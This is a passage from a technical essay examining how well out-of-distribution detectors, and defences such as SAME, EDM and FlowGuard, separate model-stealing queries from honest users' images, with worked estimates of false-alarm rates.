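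The numbers in the paper point to the false-alarm rate instead. One clue is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which Mei and colleagues also report. Precision is the share of queries labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector finds. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test.

For the clothing classifier, confidence has an AUPR of 89.76% with an AUROC of only 59.90%. Such a weak detector can reach such a high AUPR only if most of the test queries are positive. Let A be the AUROC and k the number of negatives for each positive. For a given A, AUPR is highest when a fraction A of the positives rank above every negative and the rest rank below every negative. Integrating precision over recall then gives an upper limit:

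AUPR ≤ 1 − k · log((1 + k) / (A + k))

With A = 0.599, an AUPR of 0.8976 requires k to be about 0.27 or less, so at least 79% of the queries must be positive. The simulated thief has 60,000 digits to send and the clothing test set contains 10,000 images, so 86% of the queries are malicious. If the benign queries were the positive class, AUPR couldn't exceed 0.65.

The smaller benign sets support the same conclusion. As the number of STL classes falls from nine to seven to three, the AUPR of confidence rises from 96.56% to 97.28% to 98.79%, even though its AUROC falls slightly. Removing benign images makes malicious queries a larger share of the test, which should raise AUPR if malicious queries are the positive class and lower it if benign queries are.

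This shows which class is positive for AUPR but not necessarily for FPR95, because a paper can use different conventions for the two measures. For example, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports AUPR twice, once with each class as positive, but always treats OOD images as negative for FPR95.

The flower classifier's results suggest that the benign queries are the negatives and that FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%, although this contradicts the paper's own wording. A false positive rate is a fraction of the negative queries, so its possible values depend on how many negatives there are. The classifier's accuracy, 88.82%, is 151/170 to two decimal places, so its test set very probably contains 170 images, an eighth of the 1,360 in Flower-17. Its two false positive rates, 51.18% and 63.53%, are 87/170 and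 108/170 to the same precision. If the negatives were instead the 15,620 indoor scenes in the thief's collection, the chance of both rates matching a multiple of 1/170 by accident would be roughly one in 3,400.

If the inference is right, the two benign scenarios can be compared directly, because the malicious queries alone determine the threshold and they are the same clothing pictures in every MNIST row. The energy detector would then flag 2.16% of MNIST test images and 53.08% of USPS digits at the same threshold. Suppose nine tenths of a service's benign queries resemble the MNIST test set and one tenth resemble USPS. The overall false-alarm rate would be about 7.3%, and nearly three quarters of the false alarms would come from the USPS-like queries. An operator who checked the detector only on the test set would have no warning of this higher rate.

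On the other reading, the operator would have to loosen the threshold until 95% of the USPS digits passed, and 53.08% of the thief's clothing pictures would then pass too. The operator would also need to know in advance what the honest users' images look like.

### How many alarms would be right

The tests contain far more malicious queries than benign ones, but a public service would probably receive far more benign ones. Suppose a service built on the CIFAR-10 classifier receives one million queries, of which an assumed 1% are malicious. The simulated thief has 50,000 CIFAR-100 images to send, so a 1% rate corresponds to one such attack in every five million queries. The results below are for a detector that uses energy and honest users whose photographs resemble the nine STL classes.

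| | If 58.11% is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection | If 58.11% is the miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious queries flagged, of 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,189 |
| Benign queries flagged, of 990,000 | 575,289 | 49,500 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.6% | 7.8% |

If 1% of queries are malicious, most alarms are false on either reading. On the first reading, which is more likely, an alarm raises the probability that a query is malicious from 1% to only 1.6%, and more than half of benign queries trigger an alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct at these error rates, about 38% of queries would have to be malicious on the first reading and about 11% on the second.

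The change of source doesn't explain all of this. On the more likely reading, only 2.6% of alarms would be correct even with CIFAR-10 test images as the benign queries. The change matters much more for the MNIST classifier, where energy looked excellent in the first scenario. With MNIST test images as the benign queries, 31% of alarms would be correct, compared with 1.8% with USPS digits.

An operator could choose a threshold that flags fewer queries. Mei and colleagues note that a defence may not need to catch every attack query, because a few correct answers may not be enough to train a good clone. But when 1% of queries are malicious, at least half of the alarms are correct only if the detection rate is at least 99 times the false-alarm rate, so a detector that caught half of the malicious queries could flag only about 0.5% of benign ones. Mei and colleagues don't report error rates at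 thresholds that flag so few queries, so their results don't show whether confidence or energy could meet this standard.

An operator might tolerate many false alarms if each one only prompts a closer look at the account, although 575,289 would be hard to review. If the energy detector in this example triggered Adaptive Misinformation's false answers instead, more than half of all honest queries would have their answers replaced. The same share would be affected if it triggered D-ADD's random labels. D-ADD itself returns those labels when its own detector, which judges groups of queries from one account, raises an alarm.

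### How far the result carries

The shifted tests cover two small classifiers, and all the benign traffic in each comes from a single dataset other than the training set. Few real services would have such uniform customers. The thief's images also match the training data in size and format. A thief who sent large photographs from the web might stand out more, so both scores could perform better with different surrogate data.

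The comparison also doesn't show how accurately the classifiers labelled the USPS and STL images, which affects how the false alarms should be judged. If the MNIST classifier mislabelled many of the USPS digits, its low confidence would be a good reason to warn the user that the answer was unreliable, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the user wanted to copy the model.

Mei and colleagues tested the confidence score alone, without the outlier exposure that Adaptive Misinformation uses. In a separate experiment, they measured how the full Adaptive Misinformation defence affected clone accuracy, with mixed results. It reduced the accuracy of a flower clone from 82.35% to 27.2% and that of a CIFAR-10 clone from 87.11% to 77.2%, but the CIFAR-100 clone did slightly better with the defence (51.0%) than without it (49.31%). They didn't report how the defence affected honest users in this experiment.

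Training on outliers can improve the separation of unshifted data. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network on outlier images, the AUROC of energy for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.87 to 0.94. They didn't test the fine-tuned network with benign images from another source. Such training might teach a classifier to react to unfamiliar subjects and ignore unfamiliar cameras, or it might make the classifier less confident about both.

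## Why poor but legitimate inputs look unfamiliar

Covariate shift made Mei and colleagues' USPS and STL-10 images hard to tell from a thief's queries. It can take many other forms. Li and colleagues mention added noise, typed characters in place of handwritten ones, and cartoons in place of photographs.

OOD researchers have not agreed on how detectors should handle covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) reports that earlier tests either left out covariate-shifted images or treated them as OOD. Flagging a blurred photo of a dog could therefore count as a correct detection, though the same response in a security filter would be a false alarm.

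### What blur does to the logits

The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit from a list of features h(x), which are the network's internal measurements of the image:

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The weights w_k determine how much each feature counts for or against class k. In a digit classifier, some features might respond to sharp strokes, loops or corners. Blur spreads the ink over neighbouring pixels, so the edges become fainter and the values of these features tend to shrink. The correct class then gets less support and its logit falls. The other classes had little support from the image to begin with, so they lose less.

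Both scores change when the leading logit falls, but at different rates. Let p be the current confidence. If the leading logit falls by a small amount δ while the other logits stay fixed, energy rises by about pδ and the logarithm of confidence falls by about (1 − p)δ. On a clean image, p is close to 1, so energy at first rises by almost as much as the leading logit falls, while confidence barely changes until the leading logit is close to the next-highest one.

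The invented logits below illustrate this process for a handwritten digit, with T = 1 and three classes. The attack image could be a picture of trousers that a thief sends and the classifier labels as a 1.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digit | (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.00 |
| Slightly blurred digit | (7, 2, 1) | 0.991 | −7.01 |
| Badly blurred digit | (4, 2, 1) | 0.844 | −4.17 |
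| Attack image | (6, 2, 1) | 0.976 | −6.02 |

The badly blurred digit looks more suspicious than the attack image by both scores, so every threshold that flags the attack image also flags this legitimate input.

Real networks don't always behave this way. A degraded image can excite features that happen to support some class strongly, as random noise did in Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier. Blur can also make a 3 look more like an 8. This raises the logit for 8, so the image looks less familiar by confidence but slightly more familiar by energy. Researchers therefore have to measure how often degradation makes an input look suspicious.

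### Benchmarks that count altered pictures as familiar

Yang and colleagues built tests of "full-spectrum" detection, in which altered pictures of known classes count as in-distribution and the detector should flag only images of unknown classes. For the digits test, they trained a small network, LeNet-5, on MNIST. The legitimate test images were 10,000 from MNIST, 9,298 from USPS and 26,032 from SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. The out-of-distribution images included letters, clothing, textures and the objects in CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with and without the USPS and SVHN images.

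| OOD images | Confidence: MNIST only | Confidence: all digits | Energy: MNIST only | Energy: all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 88.77 | 32.54 | 99.67 | 25.49 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 99.44 | 39.71 | 99.90 | 37.64 |
| Textures | 99.34 | 64.34 | 99.93 | 65.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68 | 52.22 | 99.88 | 50.95 |

With energy, a random legitimate digit looked more suspicious than a random letter about three times in four. (The MNIST-only values for energy may really belong to a Mahalanobis score, because the values that the paper labels Mahalanobis follow the other logit-based scores much more closely. Energy would then have started at 88.44% for letters, and the fall would still be enormous.)

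The AUROC for the mixture understates how poorly the scores separated letters from the altered digits. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, and MNIST supplies only 22% of the legitimate ones. If the same classifier produced both columns, the AUROC for separating letters from the USPS and SVHN digits alone was about 17% with confidence and below 8% with energy.

This test is harsh because house numbers make up 57% of the legitimate images, and a colour photograph of a street sign looks very different from a white digit on a black background. That probably explains why confidence fell to 39.71% against clothing here but only to about 82% in the D-ADD test, where all the benign queries came from USPS.

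Yang and colleagues also showed why the older tests had looked so easy. They built a score from the average and spread of the network's first-layer responses, which reflect an image's style and hardly any of its content. When MNIST digits were the only legitimate inputs, this score separated them from letters with an AUROC of 99.79% and from clothing with 99.94%. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on such a test without any information about which objects the images show.

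Their remedy, a score called SEM, models the density of the network's final features and subtracts the part that style explains:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Here x stands for the final features and x_n for the style statistics. If content and style are independent, only the density of the content remains. Independence is a strong assumption, but SEM reached 96.74% on letters in the full-spectrum test. It did worse when style helped distinguish the inputs. When MNIST was the only legitimate source, SEM's AUROC against textures was 77.26%, compared with 99.34% for confidence.

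A medical version of the test is closer to an honest customer's situation. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and the legitimate test images included X-rays from a German hospital and one other collection. In separating the legitimate images from CT scans, confidence had an AUROC of 11.31% and energy 13.14%. In separating them from X-rays of hand bones, confidence had 32.08% and energy 77.80%. They report no result with only Valencian X-rays as the legitimate images, so the change of hospital may not be the only cause of these failures.

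Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to a much larger problem in OpenOOD v1.5. To the ordinary ImageNet-1K test images they added three sets of altered ones:

- ImageNet-C, from which they sampled 10,000 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, with 30,000 renditions of known classes in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of ordinary photographs.

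For confidence, AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on the near-OOD sets and from 85.23% to 72.32% on the far-OOD sets. Most methods lost more than ten points on the near-OOD sets. Using signals other than the logits didn't prevent the drop. SHE, which compares a network's internal features with a stored pattern for each class, fell from 73.78% to 61.21%. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups, fell the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%, but it started lower than confidence and SHE.

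The altered images make up a little over half of this mixture, so confidence must have had a near-OOD AUROC of about 47% on them alone. That is no better than chance at separating corrupted or restyled pictures of known classes from pictures of unknown ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 54.35% on the mixture, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of the altered images correctly.

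Training can recover some of the loss. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of altered copies of each image, raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result Zhang and colleagues found in this setting. It raised the confidence score's by only about two points.

Yang and colleagues think that existing detectors rely too heavily on appearance, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) finds that every detector it tests reacts to covariate shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), however, finds that with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, detectors' success depends most on how far foreign images differ from the training data in meaning, rather than in appearance. These findings are compatible, because the 2024 experiment varies the appearance of the foreign images but keeps the legitimate ones as ordinary ImageNet pictures. It therefore doesn't show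 how detectors treat an honest user's photo from a bad camera. Yang and colleagues also suggest that networks trained on complex pictures rely more on meaning than networks trained on digits do.

Newer models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) ran a full-spectrum test, which includes altered but legitimate pictures, on models that learn from images paired with text. The altered pictures widened the spread of the legitimate scores and moved some of them towards the OOD scores. The effect depended on the method, and the best-performing method gave high familiarity scores to all the altered examples shown in the paper.

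### One score, three properties

A suspicious score can reflect an input that is hard to classify or one that is unlike the training data. A security filter treats the score as a sign of bad intent. But difficulty, unfamiliarity and bad intent can occur in almost any combination, as some invented queries to a digit classifier show.

| Query | Hard to classify | Unlike the training data | Sent with bad intent |
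|---|---|---|---|
| An MNIST digit that could be a 4 or a 9 | Yes | No | No |
| A crisp typed 7 from a customer's invoice | No | Yes | No |
| A blurred house number | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clean handwritten 3 from a well-supplied thief | No | No | Yes |
| Trousers that the classifier confidently reads as a 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Confidence responds most directly to the first property, so it would tend to flag the ambiguous digit and the blurred house number but miss both of the thief's images.

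Li and colleagues concentrate on the first two properties and give cases in which a classifier's doubt about the label does not indicate whether the input is foreign. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from more than one class, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them although they come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate these pictures from images of classes outside the 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with photographs of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes. The classifiers were about as sure of them as of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the scores did no better than chance.

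Mistakes in the training labels can make the overlap worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studies classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. It finds that they misclassify some familiar images with low confidence, and that these images' scores overlap with those of out-of-distribution images. This can happen even when accuracy looks good.

Scores that use the internal features have a related weakness, because training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

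Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of a hard set of out-of-distribution images. A far larger network with internet-scale pre-training still accepted 56.2%.

Li and colleagues' result on outlier exposure matters for Adaptive Misinformation, which depends on this technique. They trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most foreign classes but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. Those images included the nine STL-10 classes that Mei and colleagues used as benign queries. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, which rewards low confidence on a large and varied set of inputs. They did not measure false alarms here, but a defence that withholds correct answers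 when confidence is low could easily withhold more of them from people with unusual cameras after outlier exposure.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a response to Li and colleagues, reports that one near-OOD benchmark included a class from the training data among its "OOD" images. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent failures of OOD detection are therefore errors in the test that a better protocol can remove, whereas Li and colleagues describe errors that persist on clean benchmarks. The paper accepts that detectors without access to OOD examples do much worse than those with it, and says that the two findings complement and reinforce each other.

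"Wrong question" is a fair description of what the scores measure, but they are still useful. Doubt about the label often accompanies foreign content, so confidence catches many foreign images. Li and colleagues show that this connection isn't guaranteed. Detecting malice also requires a connection between foreign content and the sender's purpose, which no improvement to an OOD score can supply.

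### What the best detector would compare

A detector of malicious queries has to choose between two explanations of a query x. Let p(x | benign) be the probability, or density, with which benign users send x, and p(x | malicious) the same for malicious users. The best score is their ratio:

R(x) = p(x | malicious) / p(x | benign)

This follows from the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the lemma to OOD detection and states that thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate. The ratio therefore has the highest possible AUROC. For example, if an operator sets a limit on the false positive rate, flagging a particular kind of query x adds p(x | benign) to that rate and p(x | malicious) to the true positive rate. The operator detects the most malicious queries by first flagging those with the highest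 p(x | malicious) / p(x | benign).

Density-based OOD detection looks only at the denominator. The following example has two possible queries.

| Query | p(x given benign) | p(x given malicious) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

A one-class detector, fitted only to benign data, flags A before B because benign users send A less often. But malicious users send it a hundred times less often than benign users do, so A is good evidence that the sender is benign. B is the suspicious input, even though benign users send it ten times as often as A.

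The ratio also measures how much seeing a query should change an operator's mind. The odds that the query is malicious are R(x) times the odds before seeing it. If 1% of queries are malicious, A has a 0.01% chance of being malicious and B a 9% chance.

The two rules agree when p(x | malicious) is roughly constant. If it equals c everywhere, then R(x) = c / p(x | benign), and the rarest benign queries are also the most suspicious. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that a density score is then optimal by AUROC, because it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. The rules can also agree when p(x | malicious) varies, as long as the ratio always falls as the benign density rises.

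Whether the malicious density is constant also depends on how the inputs are represented. For example, replacing each pixel's brightness with its logarithm changes both densities at x by the same factor. This factor cancels in the ratio, but it depends on x, so it can make a constant density vary and change the ranking of inputs by either density alone.

A constant density could be a reasonable model of an attacker who probes a classifier with random inputs from across the input space. It fits surrogate data badly, because a thief who sends pictures of clothing or cats uses only a small region of that space. If the thief's data resembles the benign users' data, the ratio of the two densities is close to 1 everywhere, and even the best per-query test can do little to distinguish the thief's queries from benign ones.

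*FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors in effect assume a uniform OOD distribution, and gives a toy case in which this assumption fails. In-distribution density is higher at the point 0 than at the point 1, yet the ratio of OOD to in-distribution density is 10 at 0 and almost zero at 1. These numbers fit two bell curves with the same centre, where the OOD curve is a tenth as wide, so OOD inputs are concentrated where in-distribution inputs are most common.

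Li and colleagues use a milder example, in which familiar and foreign data follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density is exp(2x − 2), so the best detector flags large values of x. A perfect model of the familiar density scores −3 and 3 as equally unfamiliar, although the ratio is about 0.0003 at −3 and 55 at 3. Its AUROC is about 85%, compared with 92% for the ratio. A model that wrongly placed the familiar data far to the left of 0 would fit them badly but detect foreign data better, because it would rank inputs in the same order as the ratio.

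Security filters that use OOD scores often also compare a query with the training data, which can differ from what benign users send. Blurred digits may be rare in MNIST but common in the queries to a service that reads phone photographs of forms. For that service, p(x | benign) is not small for a blurred digit, and a thief has no particular reason to blur a picture, so a filter using the likelihood ratio would probably accept the query that the energy score flagged.

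*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) endorses the ratio but notes that its numerator, the OOD density, is hard to estimate. But a defender with examples of both groups doesn't have to model either density. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal classifier trained to tell the two groups apart ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does, regardless of each group's share of the training data. Atli and colleagues' filter was a classifier of this kind, and contrastive scoring applies a similar idea to language models by comparing a prompt with both benign and malicious examples.

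The guarantee covers only malicious queries that resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A defender who collects examples of past attacks could have the same trouble with a new kind of attack.

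### When flagging a blurred picture is useful

Full-spectrum benchmarks count every flag on an altered picture of a known class as an error. *ImageNet-OOD* describes another standard, failure detection, under which only pictures that the classifier labels correctly count as in-distribution. Flagging a blurred dog that the classifier would have called a cat is then a success. Zhang and colleagues favour the full-spectrum standard because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't mark a blurred dog as unknown, and because a system that refuses all flagged inputs loses the answers it would have got right.

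The right standard depends on what the system does with the flag. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the classifier was right on only about 35 in 100 of the altered ImageNet pictures. If a service attached a warning to all 100, it would help with about 65 of them and barely inconvenience the other users. But a service that treated the same flags as evidence of theft would be wrong about every honest user who had sent one of the pictures.

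## SAME and FlowGuard: replacing the score while still judging each query alone

Confidence and energy scores come from the classifier, so they reflect its uncertainty about the label. Several later defences against model stealing still treat unfamiliar queries as suspicious but measure unfamiliarity in other ways. If a poor score were the only cause of the false alarms, a better score should remove them.

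### SAME: redrawing the query

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) hides part of each query and measures how well a masked autoencoder reconstructs the whole image. The autoencoder's encoder turns the visible part of an image x into a list of numbers, and its decoder produces a complete image x̂ from that list. Xie and colleagues train it on the victim model's training images to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An autoencoder trained only on digits can often reconstruct the hidden part of a 7 from the rest, but it should do worse on a shoe.

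This error doesn't reveal every attack. In Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), the thief starts with a few genuine images (200 in this test) and alters their pixels slightly to explore the classifier's decision boundaries. The autoencoder redraws these images about as well as honest queries. SAME therefore adds an auxiliary model, F_aux, which learns to give the redrawn image the same prediction that the victim F_V gives the original. The two models tend to disagree about the altered images. The anomaly score combines both signals, with a constant α that sets the balance:

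S(x) = α · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) · ‖F_V(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

To use SAME, the operator needs the victim model's training images and has to train and run two extra networks. SAME doesn't require examples of unfamiliar images, a record of a user's earlier queries, access to the victim's internals or any change to the victim's training.

Both terms could rise for a poor photograph from an honest user. The autoencoder can't predict random camera noise in the hidden part of an image. If noise adds an independent error with variance σ² to each of n pixels and the reconstruction stays the same, the expected squared error rises by nσ². The second term could rise for a digit that looks like both a 4 and a 9, because the autoencoder may redraw it as a clear 4 while the victim model gives 9 a higher probability.

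### How SAME compared with outlier exposure and an ensemble

Xie and colleagues compared SAME with outlier exposure, the training technique behind Adaptive Misinformation, and with a score based on disagreement within an ensemble of models. The three attacks were JBDA, which alters genuine images; Knockoff, which selects surrogate images from another dataset; and DFME, which generates images from random noise. The thief sent 1,000 queries to the MNIST model and 10,000 to the CIFAR-10 model. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%, since Xie and colleagues explain that a low value keeps the detector from flagging normal queries.

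| Victim and attack | Outlier exposure | Ensemble | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JBDA | 58.70 / 84.60 | 66.06 / 79.60 | 93.30 / 27.40 |
| MNIST, Knockoff | 91.78 / 43.60 | 86.01 / 64.20 | 99.37 / 1.30 |
| MNIST, DFME | 100.00 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, JBDA | 73.68 / 63.14 | 74.17 / 69.98 | 80.66 / 58.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff | 77.82 / 59.96 | 71.27 / 73.03 | 83.84 / 44.13 |
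| CIFAR-10, DFME | 76.17 / 43.28 | 81.41 / 48.52 | 98.21 / 8.02 |

SAME is the best or joint best in every row, but on CIFAR-10 it still flags 44% of benign queries when it catches 95% of the surrogate ones. The surrogate images came from CIFAR-100, the same pairing that Mei and colleagues used, and their plain energy score reached an AUROC of 90.45%. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers differ and Knockoff chooses which images to send. Still, it suggests that SAME's lead on CIFAR-10 owes something to weak competitors. (The paper's prose is also more favourable than its table in places. For Knockoff with 6,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it gives an AUROC of 92.53%, where the table has 84.03%.)

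Xie and colleagues also varied the share of malicious queries. When 1% of queries were malicious, FPR95 was 3.90% on MNIST and 61.20% on CIFAR-10. At those rates, about 20% of alarms on MNIST and 1.5% on CIFAR-10 would be correct. But the area under the precision-recall curve on CIFAR-10 was 50.91%, far above the 1% expected from random guessing. Some of the malicious queries must therefore have stood out clearly, while the rest were hard to tell from honest traffic. A stricter alarm threshold could catch the clear ones with far fewer false alarms.

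### A thief who sent handwritten digits

The benign queries in these tests came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which also supplied the victims' training data. SAME's false-alarm rate is therefore untested for legitimate users whose data differ from the training set, though the MNIST experiment strongly suggests what would happen to them.

The Knockoff thief's surrogate images came from EMNIST-digits, another collection of handwritten digits. They show the same ten classes as MNIST, so an honest customer of a digit-reading service could easily send similar images. SAME separated them from MNIST almost perfectly. At the threshold with a 1.30% false-alarm rate, it flagged 95% of the thief's images, and it would have flagged the same images if an honest user had sent them. The experiment counts all these flags as successes because a thief sent the images.

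The honest user in Mei and colleagues' test, where the benign digits came from USPS, is in the same situation but with the label reversed. A more sensitive measure of unfamiliarity can make false alarms worse for such users, because it picks up smaller differences between collections. Longer training seems to add to this. Xie and colleagues found that the gap in reconstruction error between benign and Knockoff queries widened during training, because the autoencoder improved on the victim's data but not on the thief's. The gap would probably widen for an honest user's images from another source too.

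A false alarm can do less harm, though. Besides refusing suspicious queries, Xie and colleagues tried proof-of-work, in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives the prediction. The puzzle gets harder as the anomaly score rises. An honest user with unusual images waits longer but still gets a genuine answer, which is much better than a false one from Adaptive Misinformation.

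### Learning from examples of foreign or malicious queries

Outlier exposure and the ensemble both learn from an auxiliary set of unfamiliar images. Xie and colleagues argue that such detectors do badly when real attacks differ greatly from that set. Their results fit this explanation. With cursive Japanese characters as the auxiliary images, outlier exposure detected the generated images perfectly but did little better than chance against slightly altered digits. But they didn't test different auxiliary sets against the same attack, and altered digits would be hard to recognize as foreign whatever the auxiliary set.

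Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *Model-Guardian*, a defence against thieves who generate their queries. They trained a detector on real images and on fake ones from three sources, including the DFME attack. When it worked directly on the images, the detector caught 97.43% of DFME queries but only 56.92% of those from QUDA, an attack missing from its training data. When it worked instead on gradients, which show how the output of another pre-trained network responds to each pixel, it caught 91.74% of QUDA queries. Its average detection rate across seven attacks was 94.92%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.12%.

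Model-Guardian looks for traces that image generators leave behind, not for unfamiliarity in general, so it could avoid flagging an honest user who sends real photographs from an unusual camera. But the benign queries appear to have been CIFAR-10 test images, so the false-alarm rate is untested for users whose photographs differ from the victim's training data. It also can't be expected to catch a thief who sends real surrogate photographs.

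The ensemble in the SAME comparison came from Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*. Their defence, EDM, trains five models to agree on the correct labels of familiar images and to disagree on an auxiliary set of unfamiliar ones. If ỹ_a is model a's list of class probabilities for an unfamiliar image, the disagreement part of the loss is

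log Σ exp(cos(ỹ_a, ỹ_b)), summed over all pairs of models a < b.

The cosine is 1 when two models give identical probabilities and 0 when they put all their probability on different classes. Five models form ten pairs, so the loss falls from about 3.30 when every pair agrees completely to about 2.30 when every pair disagrees completely.

EDM uses a secret function of the image to choose which model answers, so a thief who sends unfamiliar queries gets inconsistent labels to learn from. The original version did not detect malicious queries, but Xie and colleagues turned it into a detector by treating disagreement between the models as suspicious. Kariyappa and colleagues found that the models also disagreed on surrogate datasets they had not seen in training, which is evidence against the strongest version of Xie and colleagues' objection.

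EDM has no detector, so it raises no false alarms in the usual sense, but honest users can suffer the same harm. If their images resemble the unfamiliar ones, the answer may depend on which model receives the query. Kariyappa and colleagues used the original datasets' test images as benign queries, and accuracy fell by less than 0.5%, so the harm to legitimate users with different data is untested here too.

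A defender could also train the energy score to detect malicious queries. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning widened the energy gap between familiar images and outliers. A defender could use malicious queries collected in advance as the outliers, though the detector could still miss new kinds of attack. *Categorical Inference Poisoning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence around an energy detector. It strongly distorts answers to high-energy queries and more mildly distorts answers to other unfamiliar queries.

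Categorical Inference Poisoning also tries to stop thieves who have plenty of genuine data. It picks out familiar queries that are difficult to classify and answers them in a way meant to plant a backdoor in the clone, a hidden behaviour that lets the owner recognize the copy later. An honest user's ambiguous digit also fits this description. According to the abstract, both steps preserve the model's fidelity, but it gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't identify the benign users. The claim therefore doesn't show that fidelity holds for users whose data differ from the training set.

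### FlowGuard: estimating how likely a query is

The argument for the energy score relied partly on a density that nobody had fitted to the data. Schwarzer, Holz and colleagues (2026) fit one directly in *FlowGuard*. They want to protect intrusion-detection systems in energy networks. These systems are classifiers that label network traffic as an attack or as normal. A thief could clone one and use the clone to practise disguising hostile traffic offline. The systems often return only a label, so a defence that distorts probabilities doesn't work on them.

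FlowGuard uses a continuous normalizing flow, a model that gradually moves random noise until it has the same distribution as the data. A network f_θ gives the velocity of each point z at time t, where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (data). Flow matching trains the network on points along straight lines between noise samples and real examples, to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the example.

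To score a query x, FlowGuard follows the flow backwards to the noise point z₀ from which x would have come. Its log-density is

log p₁(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f_θ/∂z) dt

Here p₀ is the standard normal density of the noise. The integral corrects for stretching. For example, a one-dimensional flow that doubles every distance spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves and its logarithm falls by log 2. FlowGuard blocks a query when log p₁(x) is below a threshold chosen from legitimate data.

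Schwarzer and colleagues expect this to work against thieves who generate their queries because such queries occupy a lower-dimensional region than real traffic. This is plausible, since a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 32 × 32 colour image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, can reach only a surface of at most 100 dimensions. But that surface could still run through the middle of the real data. Their more direct argument is that the thief's generator learns to produce queries that reveal the classifier's decisions, with no reward for being likely under the defender's model. They measured the likelihoods of queries but not the dimension of the region they occupy.

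Low likelihood is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that generative models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to their own training data, as earlier researchers found when they showed house numbers to models trained on CIFAR-10. A thief who sent such images could get them past the filter.

FlowGuard was designed for network traffic but tested only on CIFAR-10 images. Each test ran once, with 200 attack queries and 200 benign ones. Both attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, generate their queries. The comparison included PRADA, which looks for abnormal patterns in one client's queries, and FDINet, which uses the victim's internal activations. Each table cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

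| Attack | Accounts | PRADA | FDINet | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 1 | 84.0% / 0% | 54.5% / 53.0% | 96.5% / 17.0% |
| MAZE | 100 | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 53.0% | 96.5% / 17.0% |
| DisGUIDE | 1 | 83.3% / 0% | 100% / 53.0% | 100% / 17.0% |
| DisGUIDE | 100 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 53.0% | 100% / 17.0% |

FlowGuard flagged 34 of the 200 benign queries. With so few queries, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 12% to 23%. If 1% of all queries were malicious, only about one alarm in twenty would be correct.

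Part of this comes from the choice of threshold. FlowGuard's AUROC against DisGUIDE rounded to 1.000, so a lower threshold could have caught nearly all of those queries with almost no false alarms. The same change would miss many queries from MAZE, where the AUROC was about 0.92. That AUROC and the reported detection rate at 17% false alarms imply an average detection rate of only 54% to 71% at false-alarm rates below 17%.

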